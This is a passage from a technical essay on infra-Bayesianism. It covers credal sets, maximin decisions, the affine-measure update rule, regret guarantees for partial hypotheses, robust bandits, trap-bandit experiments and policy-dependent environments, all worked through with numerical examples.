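- Uncertainty aversion: if $f$ and $g$ are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a utility function $u$ and a credal set $C$ such that the agent weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when

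$$\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\ \ge\ \min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

The set $C$ is unique if the agent strictly prefers at least one act to another.

Standard expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which requires a preference between two acts to stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third act. An agent betting on urn B can violate it. With shares from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on black is worth $30, less than a certain $35. Mixing each evenly with a bet on red reverses the order, because the bets on red and black hedge each other. Their mixture wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50, while the mixture of the certain $35 with the bet on red is worth only $32.50. Certainty-independence permits this reversal because it only covers mixing with constant acts, which cannot hedge anything.

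The theorem does not show that an agent should be averse to uncertainty, or how large its credal set should be. Gilboa and Schmeidler also connect the theorem with Abraham Wald's work in statistics. If $C$ is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, their axioms lead to the minimax criterion, which Wald recommended when no prior is known.

### Credal sets as hypotheses

In infra-Bayesianism, a credal set is a hypothesis that can be true or false. In her AXRP interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every bit in an even position is 0. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives this pattern probability 1, with no restriction on the odd positions.

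Filan asks why the agent could not average the distributions in the set, as a Bayesian would. Kosoy replies that any average also makes definite predictions about the odd bits, which brings back the Bayesian's dogmatic belief that the world has low complexity. The credal set remains a true hypothesis even if the odd bits are incomputable.

### Betting against a predictor

Leaving some probabilities unspecified can protect an agent from a predictor. Suppose two yes-no questions, A and B, have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor who knows both answers, and how the agent would bet on each question, chooses which one to ask. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

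Bob is a Bayesian with a probability distribution over the answers and the predictor's choice. He assumes that his bets affect neither. Whichever question he hears, he assigns a probability of at least one half to either yes or no. Betting on the more likely answer therefore has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so Bob always bets.

The bets he plans for the two questions are both correct with probability 1/4. Otherwise the predictor can ask a question that he will get wrong. His true expected result is

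$$\tfrac14\times 1.1-\tfrac34\times 1=-0.475.$$

Bob keeps betting despite repeated losses. If his bets on "yes" keep losing, he may decide that "no" is more likely and switch, but the predictor foresees the switch. As long as Bob assumes that his bets have no influence, he will expect to gain by betting on one of the two answers.

Ingrid uses a credal set instead. It contains every distribution in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely, however the predictor chooses between the questions. If she plans to bet yes on both, the set includes this case:

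| Answer to A | Answer to B | Probability | Question asked | Result of betting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/4 | A | +1.1 |
| yes | no | 1/4 | B | −1 |
| no | yes | 1/4 | A | −1 |
| no | no | 1/4 | A | −1 |

Her expected result in this case is also −0.475. Planning to bet on only one of the questions is no safer, because the predictor can choose to ask that question only when she would be wrong, which gives her an expected loss of 0.5. Declining gives 0 under every distribution in the set, so Ingrid declines.

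Bob loses because he falsely assumes that his bets don't affect which question he hears, when the predictor takes them into account. A Bayesian who dropped this assumption could consider the hypothesis that the predictor asks whichever question he would get wrong. He would then calculate the loss of 0.475 and decline too. The example therefore counts against Bayesians whose hypotheses ignore the effect of their bets on the question, not against using a single distribution. But a Bayesian who includes this effect still needs a hypothesis about how the predictor chooses, while Ingrid can leave the choice open.

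When Bob's assumption is true, he does better than Ingrid. If a coin toss picks the question, he gains 0.05 a round on average while she gains nothing. If the questioner knows the answers but not Bob's plans, and asks a question whose answer is "no" whenever one is available, then "no" is correct three times in four. Bob can learn this and gain 0.575 a round.

Ingrid's reason to decline also depends on her being unable to randomize privately. If she could toss a coin after hearing the question, and the predictor could not foresee the result, she would be right half the time under every distribution in her set and gain 0.05 a round on average. A mixture of bets on red and black hedges in the same way. Kosoy and Appel's original theory assumes deterministic policies and treats any random number generator as part of the environment, which may be able to predict or bias it.

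### How updating can undo a plan

A learning agent also needs a rule for updating its credal set. The obvious rule is to condition each distribution separately on the new observation. Kosoy told Filan that this rule is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the agent may prefer one course of action before an observation and another after it.

Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then calls heads or tails. It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, named Match and Reverse, with these rewards:

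| Coin | Call | Reward in Match | Reward in Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1 | 0.1 |
| heads | tails | 0 | 1 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| tails | tails | 1 | 0.5 |

If the agent always calls tails, its expected reward is 0.5 in Match and 0.75 in Reverse, so it is guaranteed at least 0.5. Calling whatever the coin shows earns 1 in Match but 0.3 in Reverse, so it guarantees 0.3, as does always calling heads. Always calling the opposite of the coin guarantees 0. The best deterministic plan is therefore to call tails every time.

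The coin lands heads. This had probability one half in both environments, so conditioning them separately leaves the agent as uncertain between them as before. Calling heads now guarantees 0.1 and calling tails guarantees 0, so the agent abandons its plan and calls heads. If the coin had landed tails, it would have called tails, so it is in effect following the plan that guarantees only 0.3.

The original plan was good because the reward in Match after the coin lands tails makes up for the zero after it lands heads. Conditioning each distribution separately discards this information, as well as how well each distribution predicted the observation. A distribution that gave the observation a probability of 0.01 stays in the set and counts as much as one that gave it 0.5.

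### Affine measures and the infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel keep both kinds of information by replacing each probability distribution with an affine measure. This consists of a probability measure $\mu$ over histories, a scale $\lambda\ge 0$ and an offset $b\ge 0$. If $f$ gives the total reward for each history, the affine measure values it at

$$a(f)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

An infradistribution $\Psi$ is a set of affine measures, subject to some technical conditions. Its lower expectation is the smallest value that any of them gives:

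$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f]=\inf_{a\in\Psi}a(f).$$

A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

To describe the update, let $L$ be 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for all others, and let $g$ be the total reward under the agent's plan. Aryal and colleagues write the first step of the update as

$$(\lambda\mu,\,b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)g]\big).$$

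The measure now covers only the histories that are still possible, and its total weight has been multiplied by the probability it gave the observation. The offset now includes the expected reward from the excluded histories.

In the coin example, Match and Reverse each start with scale 1 and offset 0. After the coin lands heads, both scales fall to 0.5. The agent would have called tails if the coin had landed tails, so the offset is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Match and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse. The two calls now have these values:

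| Call after heads | Value in Match | Value in Reverse | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| tails | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent calls tails, as planned. The guarantees are the same as before the coin landed, and this holds in general. For each affine measure, the value from the remaining histories plus the new offset is

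$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[Lg]+b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)g]=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]+b,$$

which is the plan's original value. The observation therefore cannot change the ranking of plans that differ only in what the agent does after it.

The final step renormalizes the values so that a total reward that is certain to be 0 on the remaining histories has value 0, and one that is certain to be 1 has value 1. In the example, this means subtracting 0.25 from every value and dividing the result by 0.5. Both scales return to 1, and the offset becomes 0.5 in Match and 0 in Reverse. The guaranteed values become 0.1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so tails still ranks above heads.

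If the infradistribution contains only one affine measure, its offset is the same for every action, so renormalization removes it and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues tested this in four two-armed bandit problems, where their agent with a single affine measure behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

Unlike Bayes' rule, the infra-Bayesian update depends on the agent's rewards and on what it would have done in other circumstances. If the agent had planned to call heads after the coin landed tails, the offsets would be 0 in Match and 0.25 in Reverse. Calling heads would then guarantee 0.3 and calling tails would guarantee 0, so the agent should call heads.

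One can object that an agent that has seen heads has no reason to care what would have happened after tails. The usual reply is that performance guarantees for learning agents apply to a policy evaluated from the start, and an agent that plans afresh after each observation can fall short of them. In the example, planning afresh lowers the agent's guarantee from 0.5 to 0.3. This gives a designer who wants the guarantee a good reason to consider the tails case, but it is less clearly a reason for an agent deciding only what to do now.

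### Weighted mixtures and unweighted unions

An infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. For infradistributions $\Psi_i$ with prior weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, the weighted mixture is

$$\sum_i w_i\Psi_i=\Big\{\sum_i w_ia_i : a_i\in\Psi_i\Big\}.$$

The lower expectation of a weighted mixture of hypotheses is the weighted average of their lower expectations. The agent thus assumes the worst within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses. An unweighted union puts the members of all the hypotheses into one set, so its lower expectation is the lowest of the hypotheses' lower expectations.

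Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 under one hypothesis, and between 0.2 and 0.4 under another. If the hypotheses have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the worst-case expected payoff of a play under their mixture is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47. Under their union it is 0.2, however implausible the second hypothesis is.

Unlike a union, a mixture has weights, and evidence changes them much as it does under Bayes' rule. When the agent renormalizes a hypothesis, it divides by a number, 0.5 in the coin example, that acts as the probability the hypothesis assigns to the observation. The agent multiplies the hypothesis's weight by this number and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

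### Related theories of caution

Infra-Bayesianism differs from minimax over all environments because it uses a prior over sets. Minimax over all environments cannot choose between actions if each is disastrous in some environment. An infra-Bayesian agent considers only the worst case that each hypothesis allows, and it can learn that some hypotheses fit its observations better than others.

Robust Markov decision processes also use a set of possible transition probabilities or rewards, and the agent looks for a policy that does well against the worst of them. Such a set resembles a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues note that the environment in a robust Markov decision process typically does not depend on the agent's policy. Robust Markov decision processes also lack the affine measures used in infra-Bayesianism and the update rule that goes with them.

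In Peter Walley's theory of lower previsions, published in 1991, a lower prevision is the highest price an agent would pay for a gamble. It equals the gamble's lowest expected value over a credal set. If the share of red balls in urn B lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the lower prevision of the $100 bet on red is $30. Infra-Bayesianism adds scales and offsets to credal sets. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism builds on imprecise probability, the existing theory of such sets, and that its main novelty is the connection with reinforcement learning.

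### The charge of paranoia

Maximin can seem too cautious for everyday decisions. A meteor might strike at any moment, but people don't plan each day around that possibility. An agent that always prepared for the worst might use all its resources to protect itself against imagined threats.

A hypothesis affects an agent's decisions only if the agent's actions make a difference under it. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything may happen, including a meteor that ends all reward. The worst-case reward under this hypothesis is 0 whatever the agent does. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis has the remaining weight of 0.95, and two slot machines have values 0.7 and 0.3 under it. Their values under the mixture are 0.665 and 0.285, so the agent still plays the better machine.

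A precaution that would help against the meteor makes the choice less simple. Let $w$ be the weight of the meteor hypothesis, $d$ the amount by which the precaution raises its worst-case value, and $c$ the cost of the precaution under the ordinary hypothesis. The agent takes the precaution if

$$w\,d>(1-w)\,c.$$

If a shelter would guarantee a reward of 0.2 despite the meteor, an agent with $w=0.05$ builds it only if doing so lowers its reward in the no-meteor case by less than about 0.0105. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this agent would give up at most about 0.053 in that case for any precaution. A hypothesis with small weight therefore changes behavior only where guarding against it sacrifices little reward.

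This reply depends on the prior. With $w=0.5$, the agent would give up as much as 0.2 for the same shelter. The same precaution can also be worthwhile under many separate hypotheses, and their weights then add up. A hundred hypotheses with weight 0.005 each have as much influence together as one with weight 0.5.

It also matters which possibilities the designer puts into a weighted mixture. If the agent instead combines the ordinary and meteor hypotheses in an unweighted union, its worst-case value without a shelter is 0. Building a shelter reduces the ordinary value by 0.5, from 0.7 to 0.2, but also guarantees 0.2 if the meteor strikes. The agent therefore builds the shelter, however unlikely the meteor may be. In one experiment, Aryal and colleagues' agent used an unweighted union of safe and risky worlds, and its caution lowered its performance when nearly all the worlds were safe.

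Maximin also does not protect against a dogmatic prior. Suppose each of several hypotheses guarantees a reward of 1 for a different sequence of actions and 0 for any other. The lower expectation of each sequence is then the prior weight of the corresponding hypothesis, so the agent follows the sequence whose hypothesis has the greatest weight, as AIXI would.

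## What infra-Bayesian agents can be proved to learn

An agent can rank its actions using a weighted mixture of credal sets, but a ranking does not guarantee good results. Proving that such an agent learns first requires a definition of regret that applies to hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified.

### Regret measured against a guarantee

In the simplest setting, a hypothesis $M$ gives each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. After the agent acts, an adversary picks one distribution from the set for that action. The adversary may use the whole history and need not follow any fixed pattern. The reward that the action guarantees is therefore

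$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r].$$

Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a policy $\pi$ against $M$ over $T$ rounds as

$$R_T(\pi,M)=\max_{\theta}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}^\pi_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all environments that $M$ permits. The benchmark is the best guarantee available to someone who knew $M$. It is not the best reward available in the actual environment.

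Suppose we know only that an arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Playing it for 1,000 rounds guarantees at least 400 on average, which is the benchmark. If the probability is always 0.8, an agent that plays the arm every time earns 800 on average, while an agent that spends half its rounds on an arm that never pays earns 400. The second agent's ordinary regret is 400, even though it meets the benchmark in this environment. Its infra-Bayesian regret is 200, because the hypothesis also permits a probability of 0.4, and there it would earn only 200.

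Agnostic learning instead compares the agent with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes in which every learner's regret against that benchmark is exponential in the length of an episode. This result does not apply to the weaker infra-Bayesian benchmark.

A class of partial hypotheses is learnable if one family of policies brings $R_T(\pi_T,M)/T$ to zero for every $M$ in the class. Appel and Kosoy use a stricter definition that requires a single regret bound of order $T^p$, with $p<1$, for the whole class. The adversary can always choose the worst distribution for each action, so infra-Bayesian regret is never negative, and the earlier argument about Bayes-optimal policies still applies. Therefore, if a countable class is learnable and every hypothesis in it has positive weight, the policies that maximize the lower expectation of the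 weighted mixture learn the class.

### Forecasts from incomplete models

The first convergence theorem for partial hypotheses concerns an agent that only predicts. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. Given any countable collection of these models, Kosoy constructs a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every true model in the collection, of which there can be several.

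For example, an incomplete model may require every second bit to copy the one before it and leave the other bits unconstrained. If the sequence follows this rule, the forecaster's probability that the rule will hold tends to 1, both for the next pair and for a pair any fixed number of steps ahead. Incomplete models can also be probabilistic. If a sensor with three possible readings gives a uniformly random one with probability 0.3, each reading has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever process the sensor observes.

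The proof treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market. Suppose the forecaster gives a reading a probability of 0.02 when the true model requires at least 0.1. A gambler who relies on the model can pay 0.02 for a ticket that pays 1 if the reading occurs, for an expected profit of at least 0.08. Kosoy shows that the forecaster can always set prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, whatever happens next. This bounds each gambler's total profit, so the forecaster cannot keep offering such bargains and its forecasts must approach the model. She adapted the method from logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

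The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It shows that Kosoy's forecaster becomes accurate mainly about a stretch of the future whose length is chosen in advance, whereas Blackwell and Dubins's theorem for Bayesian forecasts covers the entire future.

### Robust bandits

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, added actions and proved rates. In one of her examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The expected numbers of trips from the district and on the crossing road are constant, but the split between beach and cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. Each arm is a setting of the lights, and the reward is minus the total waiting time.

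Suppose trips from the district total 0.8 and trips on the crossing road total 0.4, in suitable units, and each of the two intersections has a 60-second cycle. Dividing both cycles evenly gives a total wait of 12, however the residents split. A planner who expects everyone to go to the beach might give beach drivers a green light for 40 seconds at their intersection. The wait then falls to 11 if everyone does go to the beach, but rises to 14.3 if everyone goes to the cinema. Of all settings with this cycle length, the even division guarantees the lowest wait. Another setting may be best for other totals, so the agent has to learn the totals, but it never has to predict the split.

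With only a few arms, no new algorithm is needed. An arm's expected reward is never below its guarantee, so the best arm in hindsight earns at least the benchmark. Any bound on hindsight regret therefore also bounds infra-Bayesian regret. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, Exp3's regret bound is 167. This approach fails for the traffic lights because they have infinitely many settings, and a small change in a setting may abruptly change drivers' behavior.

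Kosoy assumes instead that the hypotheses have a linear structure. The agent observes an outcome, such as the traffic counts, and each hypothesis imposes $W$ linear equations on the expected outcome of each arm. The hypotheses themselves form part of a $Z$-dimensional space. Her algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and picks the one with the highest guarantee. It plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially. If the average fits the chosen hypothesis, the agent has earned about as much as the hypothesis guaranteed. If not, the agent has learned something. For large $T$ the regret is at most of order

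$$\frac{R}{s}\,Z^2\,W^{5/6}\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number $R$ measures the scale of the hypotheses' parameters and behaves like a condition number, which indicates how strongly a calculation can magnify errors.

The equations define a flat surface, and the expected outcomes a hypothesis permits are the part of this surface inside the set of possible outcomes. The surface must cross the boundary of that set at an angle and not just graze it. The number $s$ expresses this transversality condition, and Kosoy calls it the sine because it generalizes the sine of the angle. If the observed average lies within a distance $d$ of the surface, it lies within $(1/s+1)d$ of an expected outcome the hypothesis permits. With $d=0.01$, this bound is 0.02 when $s=1$ but 1.01 when $s=0.01$, which is too large to be of much use.

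A hypothesis that fixes the probability of one event has a sine of 1. If it fixes the probabilities of $m$ logically independent events, the sine is at least $1/m$. Kosoy also proves that some dependence on $s$ and $R$ is unavoidable. Any bound of this form must grow almost as fast as $\sqrt{1/s}$ as the sine $s$ shrinks, and at least as fast as $R^{1/3}$ as $R$ grows. When there is a suitable gap between the hypotheses, IUCB's regret grows only logarithmically with $T$.

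The arm with rewards between 0.4 and 0.8 does not fit these assumptions if the agent sees only rewards, because its hypothesis is an inequality, not an equation. Kosoy reports that hypotheses that only bound the expected reward often have poor regret bounds when there are many arms. For one family of inequalities with $D$-dimensional arms, she derives a lower bound on regret of order $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. The exponent is 0.5 for $D=5$ and 0.9 for $D=21$, and it approaches 1 as $D$ grows, so no regret bound with a fixed exponent below 1 holds in every dimension.

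### The robust decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy replaced this case-by-case analysis with a general theory in 2025. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, with which Foster and colleagues had measured the cost of exploration for ordinary hypotheses. In the robust version, the agent has an estimate $\bar M$ of the environment and chooses a distribution $p$ over actions to minimize

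$$\max_{M\in H}\Big(\max_{a'}f^M(a')-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[f^{\bar M}(a)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\Big).$$

The first two terms compare the guarantee of $M$ with the reward the agent's estimate predicts. The last term credits the agent for information, at a rate of $\gamma$. It uses a one-sided distance between sets of distributions,

$$D_H(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D_H(\mu,\nu),$$

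where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, scaled here so that its square lies between 0 and 1. The one-sided distance is zero when $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. For example, if the agent estimates that an arm pays with probability 0.6, its distance to the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.8" is zero. Its squared distance to "between 0.7 and 0.8" is about 0.0055. Evidence can count against a partial hypothesis only when it falls outside what the hypothesis permits.

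A bandit with $K$ arms shows that leaving most of the world open need not make exploration much harder. Let the estimate give every arm a probability of 0.5. Hypothesis $M_i$ requires arm $i$ to pay with probability at least $0.5+\Delta$ and permits anything on the other arms. Only arm $i$ can provide evidence against $M_i$, and there the squared distance is about $\Delta^2/2$. The agent does best to choose all arms equally often, which leaves

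$$\Delta-\frac{\gamma\Delta^2}{2K}.$$

The adversary's best choice is $\Delta=K/\gamma$, which gives $K/(2\gamma)$. This has the same order as the coefficient for the ordinary $K$-armed bandit.

For their regret bound, Appel and Kosoy use a variant they call the fuzzy coefficient. It fixes an information budget $\varepsilon^2$ and uses whichever $\gamma$ gives the smallest sum of the coefficient and $\gamma\varepsilon^2$. In the example this gives $\varepsilon\sqrt{2K}$. Over $T$ rounds, regret is at most

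$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(H)$ is the fuzzy coefficient for the worst estimate. The numbers $\beta$ and $\alpha$ bound two kinds of estimation error, each with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The second kind of error is needed because the hypotheses are partial. With ordinary hypotheses one kind would be enough, since an accurate forecast is also accurate about reward. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, and the agent keeps forecasting 0.8. The forecast agrees with the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.8", but it overstates the expected reward by 0.4 in every round. Appel and Kosoy's estimator is again a betting market, with an added pessimistic gambler who profits whenever the forecasts are too optimistic. For 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.001$,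 the market keeps $\beta$ below 14.6 and $\alpha$ below 539.

The coefficient also gives a test of learnability. If it shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and the estimation errors grow more slowly than some power of $T$ below 1, the class is learnable in Appel and Kosoy's stricter sense. If it shrinks more slowly than every positive power, the class is not learnable. There is a gap between the upper and lower bounds on regret. For example, when the coefficient is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and ignoring estimation error, the upper bound is of order $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is of order $\sqrt T$.

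For Kosoy's linear robust bandits, the theory reduces the factor $Z^2$ in the regret bound to $Z$. Its other application is reinforcement learning in episodes of $H$ steps, where the transition probabilities from each of $S$ states under each of $A$ actions are known only to lie in some credal set. Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, assuming that the hypotheses allow the adversary to keep the expected reward of an episode at or below 1.

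An important step in the proof is to discard most of each hypothesis. For each state and step, the proof keeps only one recommended action and a lower bound on the expected sum of that action's reward and a value for the next state. The outcomes of other actions are left unconstrained. This is enough because the weaker hypothesis is still true if the original was, and an agent with low regret against it also has low regret against the original.

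The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. After rescaling rewards to match, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With $S = 10$ states and $A = 4$ actions, that is 40 million episodes. The corresponding bound for ordinary hypotheses is $\sqrt{HSAT}$. With $H = 20$ steps per episode, the new bound is about 45 times as large, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes about 2,000 times as many episodes. Nobody has shown that the bound has to be this much larger. Appel and Kosoy also ignore how much computation their algorithm needs, and it is not efficient.

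### Predicting with sets of labels

Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) applies partial hypotheses to online classification. Each hypothesis $h$ gives every input $x$ a set $h(x)$ of permitted labels, and the learner also predicts a set. A prediction is correct if it contains the label that occurs and contains no label that the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy proves that, for every hypothesis class, the best possible number of mistakes over $N$ rounds is either constant, of order $\sqrt N$ or of order $N$, up to logarithmic factors.

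Every finite class $H$ belongs to the constant case. The learner can predict exactly the labels that all remaining hypotheses permit. This prediction contains no forbidden label, so it is a mistake only if the actual label falls outside it. That label then eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner makes at most $|H|-1$ mistakes.

In an example with $\sqrt N$ mistakes, every input permits labels 0 and 1, except for one unknown input $a$ that permits only 0. If the learner predicts both labels for $a$, it makes a mistake, but the label that follows is 0, which does not reveal the mistake. The learner can predict both labels the first 100 times it sees an input. If all 100 labels were 0, it then predicts only 0 for that input until a 1 occurs. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 100 mistakes on $a$ and at most one on each other input that appears more than 100 times, and there are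 at most 100 such inputs.

No deterministic learner can do much better. The adversary presents one input up to 100 times with label 0. If the learner ever predicts only 0, the adversary gives label 1 in that round instead, which causes a mistake within 100 rounds, and moves on to a new input. If the learner never predicts only 0, this input can turn out to be $a$, and then all 100 predictions were mistakes. Either way, the learner makes at least 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

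If each input can permit either both labels or only 0, independently of the other inputs, the adversary can force a mistake in every round by always choosing a new input. If the learner predicts only 0, the adversary gives label 1. If the learner predicts both labels, the adversary gives label 0, and 1 turns out to be forbidden for that input.

### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a problem they call a trap bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which arm is better. In a risky world, the better arm also sometimes gives a reward of −1,000, which never happens in a safe world. The infra-Bayesian agent uses an ordinary prior for which arm is better but an unweighted union for whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents it is compared with assign a prior probability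 to the world being risky. Regret is measured in the ordinary way, against the best policy for the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior on risk | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
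| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each play of the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The trapped arm then has an expected reward of −9.3, which is 9.6 below the other arm's. A median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one play of the trapped arm, and 609.6 to more than 60 plays. In a safe world, 39.6 corresponds to 99 rounds on the worse arm, at a loss of 0.4 each.

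The infra-Bayesian agent thus avoids a disaster that a badly wrong prior would cause, but it gets less reward than it could whenever the world is safe. A less extreme prior would also have avoided the disaster. On the same figures, a Bayesian who knows which arm gives a reward more often should avoid that arm if the probability of risk exceeds 4 per cent, so an even prior would lead to the same caution.

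In a separate experiment, the first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm because its lowest possible probability, 0.4, is higher than the first arm's. Its ordinary regret is at most 0.3 a round, while an agent that always plays the first arm can lose 0.5 a round. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities would also have favored the second arm.

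Aryal and colleagues consider it correct that the infra-Bayesian agent never switches to the first arm, however well that arm pays, because an adversary could be luring it. But the guarantee does not require the agent to avoid the first arm. Suppose the arms pay with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4 throughout 10,000 rounds. Always playing the second arm earns 4,000 on average. Exp3 earns at least 6,833, and even against the worst adversary it earns at least 3,833. Exp3 therefore gives up at most 167 of the guaranteed reward and can gain more than 2,800. Aryal and colleagues accept that their agent's regret still grows linearly.

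### Whether non-realizability is solved

Kosoy's paper on forecasting calls its setting "partially realizable", which fits all these results because each still requires some partial hypothesis to be true. If the class contains only the hypothesis that the arm pays with probability at least 0.4, and the arm sometimes pays with probability 0.39, the hypothesis is false and the theorem does not apply. Appel and Kosoy partly address this for infinite classes with an estimator that widens each of a finite number of hypotheses by a small margin to cover nearby ones. But a designer can make sure that some hypothesis is true only by including very weak ones, such as the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is always true but guarantees nothing.

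In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", though he finds it plausible that the theory brings the problem closer to a solution. His two examples of classical agents that fail outside their hypothesis class help test this conclusion.

In the first, the agent plays the worthless action Y as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1. Requiring low regret on one partial hypothesis is enough to rule out this policy. Under this hypothesis, action X gives a reward of 1, Y gives 0, and the observations may be anything. If they alternate, the policy has a regret of $T$. An agent with low regret on this hypothesis must play X in nearly every round, whatever it observes, so the requirement also rules out policies that fail on any other pattern of observations.

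The second example, with the false promises in Morse code, is harder to repair. Playing Y adds a loss of 1 there, and each observation of 1 adds a loss of 10. If the observations may be anything, the worst case is a 1 in every round, so the benchmark is an average loss of 10. If only half the observations are 1s, an agent that believes every message and always plays Y loses an average of 6 a round, which is better than the benchmark. A policy that plays Y only when earlier 0s have saved it more than it has lost by playing Y never does worse than the benchmark in any permitted environment, but it can still act on the false promises indefinitely.

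The same weakness appears with the arm that pays with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose an agent plays this arm only when its average reward so far is below 0.4, and otherwise plays an arm that pays nothing. After $T$ rounds, its expected total reward is at most about $\sqrt T$ below the guaranteed $0.4T$, so its average infra-Bayesian regret goes to zero. But if the arm always pays with probability 0.8, the agent earns only about half the available reward.

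Appel and Kosoy answer this kind of objection by saying that several hypotheses can be true at once. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis in the class must earn nearly the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. If the class also contains "between 0.7 and 0.8", an agent facing an arm whose reward probability is always 0.8 must earn nearly 0.7 a round, so it can no longer waste half its rounds. Kosoy accepts the weaker notion of regret in exchange for weaker assumptions about the environment.

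How well this answer works depends on whether the more favorable hypotheses are true. Suppose the arm pays with probability 0.8 in 99 per cent of rounds and 0.4 in the rest, at times nobody can predict. Always playing it earns 796 over 1,000 rounds. But a hypothesis that limits the probability in each round must allow for 0.4, so it guarantees at most 400. To guarantee more, the class would need a hypothesis about how often the bad rounds occur. The bandit theorems do not cover such hypotheses, because they use only hypotheses that restrict each round separately.

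## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

An ordinary environment responds only to what the agent has done, but some environments also respond to what the agent would do in other circumstances. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

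Suppose two agents both see tails, so they have the same history, and they take the same action. One receives $10,000 and the other nothing because their policies differ. An ordinary environment $\mu(o\mid h,a)$ cannot represent this, because its probabilities depend only on the history $h$ and the action $a$. In a policy-dependent environment $\nu(o\mid h,a,\pi)$, the probabilities also depend on the agent's policy $\pi$.

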